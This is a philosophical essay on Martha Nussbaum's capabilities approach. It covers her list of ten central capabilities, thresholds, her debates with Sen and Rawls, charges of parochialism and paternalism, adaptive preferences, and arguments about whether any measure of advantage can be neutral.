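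Suppose a consultant earns 200,000 a year but works almost every waking hour and has lost touch with her friends, while a librarian earns 30,000 and has free evenings. By income, the consultant is far better off. A thick theory also counts friendship and rest. Rawls could reply that the consultant is free to apply for a job at the library. That is a fair answer about her but a poor one about a cleaner who needs two jobs to pay the rent, unless Rawls also counts leisure as a primary good.

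Rawls kept his theory thin so that people could choose their own view of the good life, and Nussbaum has to show that hers leaves them the same choice. She answers partly that governments should provide capabilities and let people decide what to do with them. She also keeps the account deliberately vague, describing each part of life only in outline. Friends in England and ancient Athens, for example, had different customs about visiting, but both could enjoy each other's company and wish each other well. An official using this outline can ask whether an isolated widow has any chance of friendship without telling her whom to befriend.

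Writers on global ethics use "thick" in another sense. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains, a thick theory has a conception of the good rooted in a particular place and its traditions, while a thin theory consists of universal norms. Nussbaum wants her theory to be both thick and thin in this sense.

### From shared experience to human dignity

An outline of the good life might still only describe what people admire in the author's own society. In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Nussbaum (1987) finds an answer to this problem in Aristotle, who begins with spheres of life in which everyone has to act in some way. Everyone faces death, has bodily appetites and must share limited resources with others. Courage then means responding well to the danger of death, and people can argue about what that involves.

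Nussbaum compares this with how people learned about thunder. They first used the word for a noise in the clouds, whatever it was, so a story about Zeus and a scientific theory are rival accounts of the same noise. Likewise, Greek "greatness of soul" and Christian humility are rival answers to the question of how to regard one's own worth, which every society faces.

Nussbaum lists eight features of our common humanity from which debates about the good life can start: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, the ability to think, practical reason (planning one's own life), early infancy, fellowship with other people, and humour.

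Nussbaum grants that culture shapes all experience, but she thinks people in different cultures still have some experiences in common. An anthropologist might object that they do not. The Epicureans thought that people learn to crave meat, and the Stoics went further, claiming that babies learn to think of pain as bad because adults rush to comfort them when they cry. Nussbaum finds the Stoic story implausible. She adds that Africans and Asians use the protein in their food just as Europeans do, and that people from different countries who discuss hunger generally find that they are discussing the same problem. This is convincing about hunger, but humour varies so much that, as she admits, it takes some boldness to call it a feature of every fully human life.

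Nussbaum then asks which features a life must have to count as human. She thinks an immortal being would have values so different from ours that it would not be looking for the same good. A being with no ability to plan its life would hardly pass for human in any culture. But we can easily imagine people living without private property, so she leaves it open whether the virtues of managing property belong in an account of the human good.

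A capacity can be common to human beings and still not deserve public support. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, gives the example of cruelty. We would not call a child stunted because nobody had developed her capacity to humiliate others. It also matters little if she never learns to whistle "Yankee Doodle" while standing on her head. Someone has to judge which capabilities are valuable, and Nussbaum says that her approach is ethical from the start and does not derive its values from human nature.

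Her test in that book is whether a life without a given capability would be worthy of human dignity. She admits that dignity is a vague idea, which gets its meaning from its connections with other ideas, such as respect. Her test still leads to different decisions than a test of satisfaction would. A child with Down syndrome might be satisfied without schooling, but Nussbaum thinks we fail to respect the child's dignity if we do not develop the child's mental abilities.

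### The ten capabilities

The 2011 version of the list has ten items:

1. Life: being able to live to a normal age, and not to die early or before life is no longer worth living.
2. Bodily health: being able to have good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move about freely, to be safe from assault, including domestic violence, and to have sexual and reproductive choices.
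4. Senses, imagination and thought: being able to use one's mind with the help of an adequate education, to enjoy or create religious, literary or musical works, and to speak and worship freely.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger without overwhelming fear.
6. Practical reason: being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on how to plan one's life.
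7. Affiliation: being able to live with other people and care about them, and to have the social bases of self-respect, including protection from discrimination.
8. Other species: being able to live with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh and to enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: being able to take part in politics, and to own property and look for work on equal terms with others.

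Each item on the list is a "combined capability", meaning a person's developed abilities together with circumstances that let her use them. A woman who speaks well in public lacks the capability for political speech if the police arrest critics of the government, and a woman in a freer country lacks it if her schooling never taught her to argue a case. To secure this capability, a government has to provide schooling as well as freedom of speech.

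Practical reason and affiliation have a special role because they affect how people should enjoy all the other capabilities. Carers who feed a patient well but give her no say in her diet treat her like an infant. An employer who creates jobs without considering how people at work will treat one another neglects affiliation. Ball, in *Martha Nussbaum, Essentialism, and Human Sexuality*, observes that giving affiliation this role sets Nussbaum apart from liberal theorists who base human dignity on reason alone.

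Rawls would recognise much of the list, including liberty of conscience, political rights and the social bases of self-respect, but it omits income and includes mobility. Nussbaum can therefore answer people who ask why public money should pay for a ramp and not a cello. Moving about freely is part of bodily integrity, whereas playing the cello is one of many ways to use the imagination. A gifted cellist is presumably entitled to some creative outlet, such as a school choir, but not to the instrument she wants. This answer depends on a judgement about what a dignified life includes, as Rawls suspected any such answer would.

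The property rights in the tenth item are harder to derive from shared experience, since Nussbaum had accepted that people could live human lives without private property. *Creating Capabilities* suggests another reason for them, which is that owning land can protect a woman from domestic violence by giving her a way to leave. This is a good argument for equal rights wherever people own things privately, but it does not show that a village wrongs its members if they choose to farm all their land in common.

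### Why Sen does not want a list

Sen refuses to fix a list in advance because he wants the public to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, replies that we can then learn very little from his approach about what a just society owes people. His comparisons can show that girls in one country get less schooling than girls in another, but not how much schooling every girl has a right to.

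Nussbaum adds that we cannot say whether capabilities should be equal until we know which ones we mean. Equality seems right for the vote, but it would be absurd for a government to worry much about everyone's capability to play basketball. For health, a lot depends on how the capability is described. A government can try to give everyone equal access to the social conditions of good health, but it cannot make everyone equally able to be healthy, because part of that is luck.

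The disagreement comes partly from a difference of purpose. A researcher comparing countries needs no fixed list, since new problems may suggest new comparisons, while someone drafting a constitution has to choose which rights to include. Nussbaum describes her list as a proposal that anyone may challenge. She would defend including play, for example, by pointing out that many women do all the housework after a full day of paid work, which leaves them little chance to see friends, take part in politics or look after their health.

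Nussbaum thinks the quality of such arguments should determine what goes on the list, because injustice may have shaped people's preferences. A majority that saw no point in educating girls could not settle the matter by vote. But someone has to assess the arguments, and if judges or constitution-makers do it, the public may have little more say than it would over a philosopher's list. She replies that most questions stay with ordinary politics, and that people need some protection on the few that matter most.

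Sen's approach is more ambitious than Nussbaum's in another respect. He thinks capabilities could support a full assessment of how well people live in a country. Nussbaum declines to offer one, because it would require a complete account of what is valuable, and citizens disagree about that.

### A minimum of everything

Nussbaum holds that justice requires a government to bring every citizen up to an ample minimum level, or threshold, of each of the ten capabilities. A large amount of one capability cannot make up for too little of another, and neither can money. A government that bans someone's religion treats her unjustly even if she is rich, healthy and safe.

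This makes the list work quite differently from an index, as we can see by returning to the three people scored from 0 to 10 on health and education.

| | Health | Education | Below a threshold of 4 | Below a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 8 | 3 | Education | Education |
| Eva | 5 | 4 | Neither | Education |
| Finn | 4 | 7 | Neither | Health |

Eva came last in the index at every weight the citizens thought reasonable. With a threshold of 4, however, only Dev has a claim, because his good health does not compensate for his poor schooling. With a threshold of 5, all three have claims. Nobody has to decide how much health is worth in units of education, but who has a claim now depends on where the threshold is set. Nussbaum leaves this mostly to each country's constitution, courts and legislature, and recommends a level that is challenging without being utopian.

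For some capabilities, the threshold is equality. A country that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, however much influence those votes gave them. Religious freedom must also be equal. If employers arrange the working week around the Christian holy day and dismiss Jews who refuse to work on Saturdays, Jews have some freedom of worship but less than Christians. Education may also require something close to equality, but housing probably does not, so long as everyone has a decent home. Nussbaum's theory has no rule for inequalities above the thresholds, and she calls it only a partial theory of justice.

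A poor country may be unable to provide all the central capabilities at once. Some parents in India keep their children out of school because the family needs the child's wages to survive. Nussbaum thinks this choice is tragic, because whichever option the parents choose, someone goes without what justice requires. An economist would ask how best to trade off food against schooling, and one option can still be clearly better. But the government should ask how to prevent families from facing the choice at all. The Indian state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the wages the children lost, and Nussbaum credits the programme with almost eliminating illiteracy there.

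A finance minister with a limited budget has to decide what to pay for first. *Disadvantage*, by Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, recommends looking for advantages that lead to others. Nussbaum applies this suggestion to Vasanti, a poor woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. Vasanti depended on a loan from her brothers, who could demand the money back or turn her out of the house. A loan from SEWA, an organisation for self-employed women, ended that dependence and helped her to stay away from her husband, earn a living and take part in politics. A minister who puts credit for women first for this reason does set priorities among capabilities, but only to get everyone above all ten thresholds sooner.

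### Leaving room for different lives

A list that covers so much of life could easily end up prescribing how people should live. Nussbaum's main safeguard, like Sen's, is that governments should provide capabilities without requiring people to use them, so people may avoid politics, for example, or never play games. She sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability for health. Arneson would make an exception for health and let governments push people into healthy habits. Nussbaum and Sen both reject this because they value choice.

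She does make an exception for children, who may have to go to school because they will need an education to have real choices as adults. She makes another for dignity. Suppose a government gave every citizen a penny and humiliated anyone who did not hand it back in payment for respectful treatment. Everyone would have the option of respect, but Nussbaum thinks a government must simply treat people with respect. She would also forbid slavery even when someone agrees to it by contract.

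Other cases are less clear. Adults may want to sell an organ, take hard drugs or box without gloves, and so risk destroying some of their own capabilities. Nussbaum leaves most of these questions to ordinary politics. She also holds that people with severe cognitive disabilities, who may be unable to make some choices, are entitled to the same ten capabilities as everyone else. In her view, if someone cannot choose how to vote, a guardian may vote on her behalf.

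Her other safeguard is that each country can specify the items to suit its own history and traditions. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that one general capability can take many concrete forms. Countries may differ, for instance, over what counts as adequate shelter or how schools should teach. The list does not settle how far a right to abortion should extend, though it includes relevant considerations such as bodily integrity.

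The freedom not to use a capability protects individuals who want to live unusually, while local specification protects countries that want to organise themselves differently. Local specification does not help a hermit whose neighbours' traditions have no place for hermits, so he has to rely on the freedom not to use a capability.

### From Aristotle to an overlapping consensus

In her early work, Nussbaum's reason for guaranteeing a capability was that a good human life includes the functioning it makes possible, so people with another view of the good life could reject her list. In a 1987 paper, she wrote that if we could rule out conceptions of human worth that rely on original sin, it would be "moral work of enormous significance". A government that adopted this reasoning would be taking sides against a doctrine that many Christians hold.

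Ball notes that Nussbaum changed her approach around the time Rawls published *Political Liberalism* in 1993. Her 1992 defence of "Aristotelian essentialism" appeared again in another journal a year later, with "universalism" in place of "essentialism" in the title. In a paper she first delivered in 1994 and published in 1998, she explicitly said that people with different conceptions of the good could reach an overlapping consensus on the capabilities. She also came to deny that the approach rests on any theory of the human being "that goes beneath politics".

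On this new account, a Christian can accept the list for her own reasons and still believe in original sin, because the government takes no position on that doctrine. Nussbaum (2014) describes capabilities as a space in which people can pursue their own religious or secular conceptions of human flourishing.

Nussbaum now relies on dignity for much of what she earlier based on Aristotle's account of human functioning. Formosa and Mackenzie, in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, observe that dignity is foundational to the more recent versions of her theory. The list changed much less. All eight features of common humanity from 1987 have some counterpart among the ten capabilities of 2011. Humour has become part of play, for example, and what she said about infants' early attachments fits under emotions. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, describes the theory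 as Aristotelian in its account of flourishing and Rawlsian in its political justification.

It is reasonable for Nussbaum to find a better justification for a list she already believes in. But the political justification should exclude some of her earlier arguments, and it is not clear that she has given them all up. In *Creating Capabilities* she still defends play partly because it helps to constitute "a worthwhile human life". Someone who thinks recreation is a distraction from serving God would not accept that premise. Johnson concludes in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities* that she cannot defend her theory as political liberalism and should openly defend it as a comprehensive liberal doctrine.

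### What the three people can claim

A wheelchair user, a monk and a salaried worker may each have an income of 20,000 a year. Income is not on Nussbaum's list, so we have to look at what each person can do with it.

The wheelchair user has a claim because moving about freely is part of the third capability. Nussbaum thinks this person's difficulty has a social cause. Wheelchair racers finish marathons ahead of the runners, so the lack of ramps and of buses with lifts is what holds wheelchair users back elsewhere. Every society already adapts its buildings to the average person's limitations, since nobody builds staircases that only giants could climb. The city should therefore change its buses and buildings. An extra 6,000 for taxis might get the wheelchair user to work, but she would still be shut out of places that everyone else can enter, which affects her self-respect as well as her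 mobility.

She also could not afford to support her ageing father while living decently and getting about. Under the list, he has his own claims to food, shelter and care. Nussbaum regards it as a tragic choice when women give up work to look after elderly relatives, and suggests public care for the old as one solution. If the city made these changes and the wheelchair user still had slightly less to spare than the worker, we could not tell from the list whether that was unjust.

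Rawls had to explain how 20,000 could be an advantage to a monk who had vowed to own nothing. Nussbaum does not need to claim that it is one, because she asks whether the monk could eat more, own things, marry or leave. If he could, his vow does not put him below any threshold. The answer might change if his parents had sent him to the monastery at seven and he had learned nothing there except prayers. No law would stop him from leaving, but he might never have developed the ability to reflect critically on his life. He would then lack the sixth capability, even if he were content.

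The worker is entitled to adequate shelter, and he can already afford it, so he has no claim to the house he wants. Nussbaum reaches this result because a life in a decent rented flat can be worthy of human dignity, and Rawls reaches it because he expects people to fit their ends to a fair share of income. The worker may still have a complaint if his landlord can evict him at a week's notice, since Nussbaum agrees with Wolff and de-Shalit that people must be able to count on their capabilities in the future. That complaint would entitle him to a secure tenancy. To claim a house, he would have to show that renters cannot have some other capability on the list, such as a family life or the respect of their neighbours, and that better treatment of tenants would not solve the problem.

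## Is the list parochial or paternalist?

Nussbaum's list entitles a wheelchair user to accessible buses but does not entitle a salaried worker to a house, because Nussbaum judges that a dignified life requires only the first. People who doubt her right to make such judgements bring three charges. The list may be parochial in content, because its items reflect the values of one culture. It may be parochial in method, because a philosopher drew it up without involving the people whose lives it would affect. Or it may be paternalist, because a government that followed it would override what people want. A list can be open to one charge and not to the others. For example, a philosopher working alone might list ten things that everybody values, and a village assembly might draw up a list that many of the villagers detest.

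### Whose values are on the list?

According to *Political Morality and Culture*, a review essay on Nussbaum, philosophers typically assume without argument that their conception of justice could hold in every society. *Who secures women's capabilities in Martha Nussbaum's quest for social justice?* gives a historical reason to distrust this assumption, citing Pratap Bhanu Mehta, who connects universalism with imperialism. It adds that universalists have tended to presume, rather than show, that people share interests and needs.

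In *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice*, D'Amato (2017) argues that Sen and Nussbaum rely on a liberal humanism that they consider universal but that is "actually quite provincial". This humanism puts individual freedom and equal participation in democratic politics at the centre of justice. D'Amato thinks aid workers should help a community gain whatever capabilities it collectively chooses, even if it does not choose them democratically or value everyone's freedom equally.

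D'Amato's proposal would stop outsiders from imposing their values on a community, but it would still let a few members impose theirs on the rest. If the elders of a village decide that only boys need a school, an aid worker who builds it sides with the elders against the girls. Still, this problem with D'Amato's alternative does not show that Nussbaum's list is universal.

Nussbaum argued in 2003 that the language of capabilities belongs to no single tradition, because people in every culture ask themselves what they are able to do. They probably do, but they may answer the question differently. Her comparison of the American and Indian constitutions is more relevant. The American constitution mostly lists what the government must not do, such as restrict speech. The Indian constitution states that all citizens shall have freedom of speech, and it explicitly allows special measures to help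 women and the lower castes. Nussbaum prefers the Indian approach because a woman whose family threatens her with violence if she leaves the house cannot take part in politics, however little the state interferes with her. So the list is not simply American, although the drafters of the Indian constitution drew on British and American law.

Nussbaum also denies that it is colonialist to suggest that oppressed people have adapted their wishes to their position. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, who wrote in a British prison that Indians had developed "the mentality of a good country-house servant". Nehru thought that recognising this was a step towards independence. But he was describing his own people. The same words from a British official would have been an insult, and an American philosopher who says something similar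 about Indian women speaks with less authority than he did.

One item, the capability to live in relation to animals and nature, does seem to have come from a particular region. It was not in Nussbaum's first draft. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on it, saying that no life without it could be truly human for them. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the item a romantic flourish at a time when people were suffering. Nussbaum concedes that there is no international consensus on it and that we should have less confidence in it, but she keeps it. She takes comfort that nobody has to use the capability. That will not satisfy a critic in a poor country, because her government has to pay for parks whether or not she visits them.

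Charusheela (2009), in *Social analysis and the capabilities approach*, instead finds ethnocentrism in Nussbaum's social analysis. She starts from an exchange in which she thinks Nussbaum misread a critique by Nkiru Nzegwu. Anyone who applies the list to a particular woman needs an account of how her society works. Suppose a visitor sees that no woman sits on a town's council and concludes that the women there have no political control over their environment. If the women have their own assembly, which sets the market rules and can fine men, the visitor has misapplied a sensible item because she does not understand the town.

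Charusheela reports that Nussbaum generally answers postcolonial critics by saying that people who abandon universalism end up as relativists. This is a fair reply to someone who denies that any norm holds everywhere, but it does not help the visitor, who could accept all ten items and still be wrong about the town. Other feminist critics add that Western theorists blame local tradition for poverty caused in large part by a world economy that the West dominates. A theorist can correct either mistake only by learning more about the place, partly from the people who live there.

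### Whose voices count?

In *Poverty, Well‐Being, and Gender* (2003), the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that parts of Nussbaum's list reflect the life of an educated Western woman more than the lives of the poor. She thought theorists should pay more attention to what poor women themselves demand.

Nussbaum had talked to Vasanti and other poor women in India. One of them, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for lower pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, and she did not think it wrong that her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached their village, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished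 and apparently felt no anger. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most in their lives, they said, "We are cleaner now."

Nussbaum replied to Okin in *On Hearing Women's Voices* (2004), but her earlier book already outlines a defence, because she never claims there to derive the list from interviews. She argues for the list from the idea of human dignity. She then consults people because they may notice something she has neglected, because agreement across many cultures makes a political consensus more likely to last, and because she thinks their desires deserve some respect in themselves. If the great majority of people had long felt no desire for these capabilities, she would lose one important political reason for guaranteeing them, though not every reason.

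The interviews changed Nussbaum's mind about property. Early versions of the list gave it little prominence. She taught at an American law school, where she heard about property rights mainly from libertarians who opposed redistribution, and this had distorted her view. In India she found that women cared intensely about inheriting on equal terms with men and owning land in their own names. She concluded that her thinking had been "muddled" and gave property a much larger place.

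This is good evidence that she listened, but her choice of whom to listen to limits what it proves. She drew on women's groups that were run on principles of equal dignity and freedom from intimidation. Those principles protect a timid woman from being shouted down, but they also make it less likely that anyone in the groups thinks a wife should obey her husband.

Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning About Well-Being*, asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on her own moral authority. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument, Nussbaum justifies the list partly by comparing moral theories with firm intuitions, such as the conviction that rape damages human dignity, and keeping the theory that fits them best. She also asks what people want, but counts only informed desires. In both cases someone has to decide which intuitions are mistaken or which desires are uninformed, and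 Jaggar objects that the powerful have the "final authority" to do so. People who disagree with the list are the most likely to have their intuitions or desires dismissed. The list may therefore omit capabilities that belong on it and keep some that don't.

Nussbaum replies to critics of this kind that no acceptable procedure is free of values. She discusses the philosopher Jean Hampton's test for whether someone in a close relationship is exploiting another person's love. The test assumes that people have equal worth and that each has certain legitimate interests. But we can't say whether a husband who forbids his wife to take a job has harmed her legitimate interests until we know whether being able to look for work is a basic good. Jaggar prefers to make open discussion the main justification for the capabilities. Somebody would then have to insist that women be allowed to speak without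 being threatened, and Nussbaum's list already includes these protections.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants a procedure without values, but Jaggar's criticism does not depend on one. She accepts capabilities and wants their defenders to be open to criticism. *The Seductive Quality of Central Human Capabilities* also questions how Nussbaum can know that her list is right, and favors Sen's appeal to public deliberation. A discussion with a few fixed rules can still reach a result that whoever set the rules dislikes. Nussbaum says that anyone may contest her list, but Jayamma can remove an item only by persuading Nussbaum. Kao, however, sees a risk that a list cultures could revise without limit might lead to the relativism that Nussbaum opposes.

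### Choosing for other people

A review of Nussbaum's *Sex and Social Justice* in the London Review of Books describes feminists who dislike it when men tell them how to live, and who therefore wonder whether they should tell other women how to live. Nussbaum does not think this worry should silence them. Whether her list is paternalist depends on whether a government following it would override a woman's choices about her own life or disregard her opinion about what everyone should be entitled to.

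Nussbaum can largely answer the charge about women's own lives, because adults generally need not use the capabilities on her list. She gives the example of Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil and wished in some respects to return to it. When a political lobby asked her to support compulsory veiling, she vehemently refused. She thought men should restrain themselves and other women should remain free to choose. A government that followed Nussbaum would protect both Hamida Khala's choice to wear the veil and other women's choice not to.

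The idea of capability alone does not provide this protection. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, argues that a capability theory can consistently include some paternalism. Adults often choose on impulse and damage their own interests, so a government might have good reason to promote certain functionings as well as capabilities. A generous welfare state might also require people who benefit from it to learn to read or to speak a language that employers use. Someone could therefore accept capabilities as the measure of advantage and still support much more interference than Nussbaum would.

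Nussbaum disregards some people's opinions about what belongs on the list. When a society chooses its basic principles, she says, a habitual preference not to have a listed item will not count, but an equally habitual preference to have it will. She defends this by comparing it with religious liberty. A state can require everyone to respect freedom of conscience without first asking whether everyone wants it, and people remain free to follow a mistaken creed. If every desire counted, including corrupt ones, a passing majority could take these freedoms away.

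That is a good reason to put the right to vote beyond the reach of a majority, but it does not show that an objector is wrong. A woman who believes that political equality offends God can fairly point out that Nussbaum discounts her opinion as a product of upbringing, but not the opinion of a liberal whose upbringing shaped him just as much.

### Adaptation or disagreement?

Nussbaum treats the two differently because people can adapt their preferences to unjust circumstances. She cites Sen's example of a survey that a public health institute carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers rated their own health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, and none of them chose "indifferent", although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Nussbaum adds that privileged people can adapt too, and may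 be unusually discontented once the person who pampered them has gone.

The social theorist Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He was suspicious of any desire that people form by adjusting to what they cannot have. Nussbaum thinks this is too sweeping. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and many short boys want to be basketball stars. People usually give up such hopes because they have to, and are often better off for it. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma's case is different because Jayamma had a right to equal pay.

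On this account, we need to know what people have a right to before we can call a preference adaptive. A critic can then challenge an injustice that its victims accept, as Nussbaum does in the brick kiln case. But the same reasoning could protect the list from every objection if rejecting an item were enough to show that someone's preferences had adapted. A defender of the list could then dismiss the views of a contented nun, or of a villager who sees no need for private property.

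We can tell these cases apart only with evidence that does not come from the list. We have plenty of it for the widows, because a doctor can examine a woman who says she is well and find that she is anaemic. She would be mistaken about her health, whatever she thinks about women's rights. The women in Andhra Pradesh had known no other way of living, and they changed their minds when they learned more. Jayamma is harder to judge, because she knew what the men earned. Nussbaum says Jayamma believed unequal pay would never change. If so, we could learn more by asking whether she would want equal pay if she could have it than by asking whether she minds.

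Nussbaum's own test is whether people's preferences change in only one direction. Women who learn to read are glad of it and do not want to become illiterate again, and she says the same of sanitation and of learning to resist domestic violence. But she also reports that people used to living close to nature can get used to living without it, and vice versa, so the test gives less support to including that item on her list.

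But people also change in ways they don't want to reverse for reasons unrelated to justice. Few drivers want to give up their cars, and a religious convert may never wish to go back. Nussbaum also has to explain why some women in Iran seem to have campaigned for restrictions on all women. She replies that they are very unlikely to have foreseen or wanted such a repressive regime, and that the regime has not been stable. The regime had lasted about twenty years when she wrote, and nobody can know what those women foresaw without asking them.

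A fairer test would fix the conditions before anyone hears the answer. The woman should know what the alternatives are like, be able to refuse without risking a beating or hunger, and speak where neither her husband nor the aid worker can hear. If a former lawyer who has entered a convent meets these conditions and still prefers obedience to independence, she disagrees with Nussbaum, and a critic who keeps looking for hidden damage is no longer relying on evidence. The conditions involve a value judgement, because they assume that people judge better when they are safe and informed. Many defenders of obedience could accept that assumption, since few would say their view depends on fear or ignorance.

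### What people say in interviews and surveys

Several researchers have asked people what a good life requires. Clark interviewed poor people in a South African township and a rural village, who stressed jobs, housing, education and income. Their answers overlap with much of Nussbaum's list but put more emphasis on earning a living. For *Disadvantage* (2007), Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed nearly a hundred people in England and Israel, including disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them. They asked which capabilities mattered most, using Nussbaum's categories and some additions, such as being able to do good to others. Six of Nussbaum's items came up most consistently: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and senses, imagination and thought.

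The World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, published from 2000, drew on discussions with far more people, over 60,000 poor women and men in about 60 countries. Researchers asked some of them what it meant to live well or badly. The answers centred on having enough to live on, being healthy, getting on with other people, feeling secure, and being free to choose and act.

These results weaken the charge that the list merely reflects Western tastes. People in very different places name health, security and good relations with others without a philosopher suggesting them. They agree less on other items. Few people facing hunger are likely to name play or a relationship to nature first, though perhaps only because hunger is more urgent.

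The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025, surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. They rated themselves from 0 to 10 on matters such as happiness, health, purpose, character and relationships. Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest. The researchers chose the topics, so we cannot infer from the scores whether Indonesians and Japanese would have picked the same ones. The scores may also reflect differences in how people answer surveys, and the Bengal survey gives us reason not to treat self-ratings as a measure of how people are actually doing.

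Agreement on which capabilities belong on the list does not determine how much weight each should get. Wolff and de-Shalit's interviews suggest which capabilities people put near the top, but not how much extra health would make up for one less year of school, or whether any amount would.

People may also want something for themselves that they would deny to others. A man may believe that a good life includes owning land without agreeing that his sister should inherit half the farm. Nussbaum admits that in her interviews she heard mostly what women want for themselves, and that what men are willing to grant them is a separate question.

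A survey cannot justify an item on the list by showing that it is popular, since people can share bad desires as well as good ones. People who name the same item may also have different reasons for it. One father may want his daughter to go to school so that she can read scripture, and another so that she can question it. Both would tell an interviewer that education matters, but they might not accept the same school.

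## The argument that no measure of advantage is neutral

A father who wants his daughter to read scripture and a father who wants her to question it both value education. An official who measures education still has to decide which skills to test, and whichever she chooses, one of the fathers may think she has tested the wrong ones. Critics of neutrality believe that every measure of advantage has this difficulty. We can set out their argument in four steps:

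1. Anyone who measures advantage must select what counts and decide how much it counts.
2. Any selection will make followers of some permissible ways of life count as better or worse off than they believe they are.
3. Only a view of the good life can justify such a selection.
4. So no measure of advantage is neutral.

### What follows from having to select

The first premise is hard to deny. Someone who compares people by income has chosen one thing and given it all the weight, and even someone who counts options must decide what counts as one option.

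The second premise looks easier to avoid, because we could ask people how well off they are and accept their answers. In a 1987 note that Lehning quotes, Arneson wrote that a welfarist measures each person's opportunities by that person's own valuation of them, and that Sen's approach is partly perfectionist to the extent that it does not.

Self-assessment fails as a measure of advantage when we compare people, because their assessments can conflict. Suppose a monk believes that he is better off than any worker, and a worker believes that he is better off than any monk. An official who ranks either one higher contradicts the other, and one who ranks them equal contradicts both. Lehning reports a related objection to equality of welfare by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that people understand welfare in such different ways that it is meaningless to compare one person's with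 another's.

So the first two premises seem true, but they show only that a measure cannot be neutral in effect, and hardly any institution is. Nothing follows from them about anyone's aims or reasons.

Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, gives a useful test of whether a justification for a policy is neutral. The test sets aside any support that the reasons for the policy get from controversial claims about what gives life meaning or about ultimate human nature. The justification is neutral if the remaining reasons are still strong enough to support the policy and all reasonable members of society can appreciate them.

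Lowry also points out that a policy's effects can weaken its justification. Suppose a state promotes a common national identity because people who share one are more willing to pay for welfare programmes. The state does not claim that the majority's culture is superior, but minorities bear most of the burden, so they can reasonably find its reasons less convincing. Lowry thinks the state must then give them suitable minority rights. Similarly, if a measure of advantage repeatedly overlooked the losses of one religious group, its members would have good reason to ask for a better justification.

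### What could justify a selection?

The argument therefore depends on its third premise, that only a view of the good life can justify a selection. Nagel defended a version of this premise in his criticism of Rawls. In a passage Lehning quotes, he says that a choice situation designed to produce agreement must restrict the grounds on which people may choose, and that only a conception of the good can justify these restrictions.

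"A view of the good life" can mean several things. An official who counts literacy as an advantage may believe that scholars live better than farmers, or only that reading is useful to both. She may also count it because people who cannot read find it hard to check what their government is doing. This last reason concerns how citizens stand towards one another, and she could hold it without any opinion about whether reading makes a life better. Rawls uses reasons of this kind to defend primary goods. In *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, Anderson defends capabilities as a public standard and uses such reasons to choose which capabilities matter. If they are right, the third premise is false for many items.

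Other items are harder to justify in this way. A dying patient in severe pain may never vote or work again, so relieving her pain does little for her as a citizen. The relief is still plainly an advantage to her, but counting it as one assumes that pain is bad for people. The philosopher Charles Larmore would allow this assumption, because he holds that a state needs to be neutral only about matters that people in its society actually dispute. Lehning quotes him as saying that a liberal has no reason to ignore something that everyone agrees is part of a good life. The few people who think that pain purifies the soul can decline pain relief.

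Together, these two replies cover what citizens need and what nobody seriously disputes, but not disputed goods such as contact with nature. They also give little guidance on how to weigh goods against each other. Two people may agree that health and education both matter and still disagree about how much schooling is worth a year of illness.

Dworkin's equality of resources relies on a market, in which prices depend on what everyone wants, and on hypothetical insurance against disabilities and lack of talent. This might seem to supply weights without any official choosing them. Larry Alexander and Maimon Schwarzschild argued in 1987 that it fails. As Lehning describes their argument, Dworkin must either leave special needs out of the measure, which seems unfair to disabled people, or include them and end up equalising welfare after all. They concluded that nobody can measure resources neutrally,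 and that liberals should defend liberalism as part of a theory of the good. But they considered only Rawls and Dworkin, and Lehning thinks Sen succeeds where those two failed.

### Nelson and Lehning on capabilities

Nelson (2008), in *From Primary Goods to Capabilities*, argues that the capability approach fails a requirement of neutrality that both Sen and Nussbaum accept. As he presents them, capability theorists claim that their capabilities are, like Rawls's primary goods, rational to want whatever else one wants. If so, a government could develop these capabilities in everyone without favouring any conception of the good. Nelson attributes the approach's failure to be neutral to its origins in Rawls's theory, and he doubts that Rawls's own account of primary goods is coherent.

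The requirement is demanding because a capability fails it if even one permissible way of life has no use for it. Consider the capability to reflect critically on one's life (the example is not Nelson's). Someone whose religion values unquestioning obedience may see no use for it. The usual reply, that nobody has to exercise a capability, works well for voting. But people learn critical reflection through years of schooling, and a woman who has learned to question her faith cannot easily return to believing without question. Johnson similarly argues that practical reason, as Nussbaum understands it, can require people to realise and support functionings they morally disapprove of.

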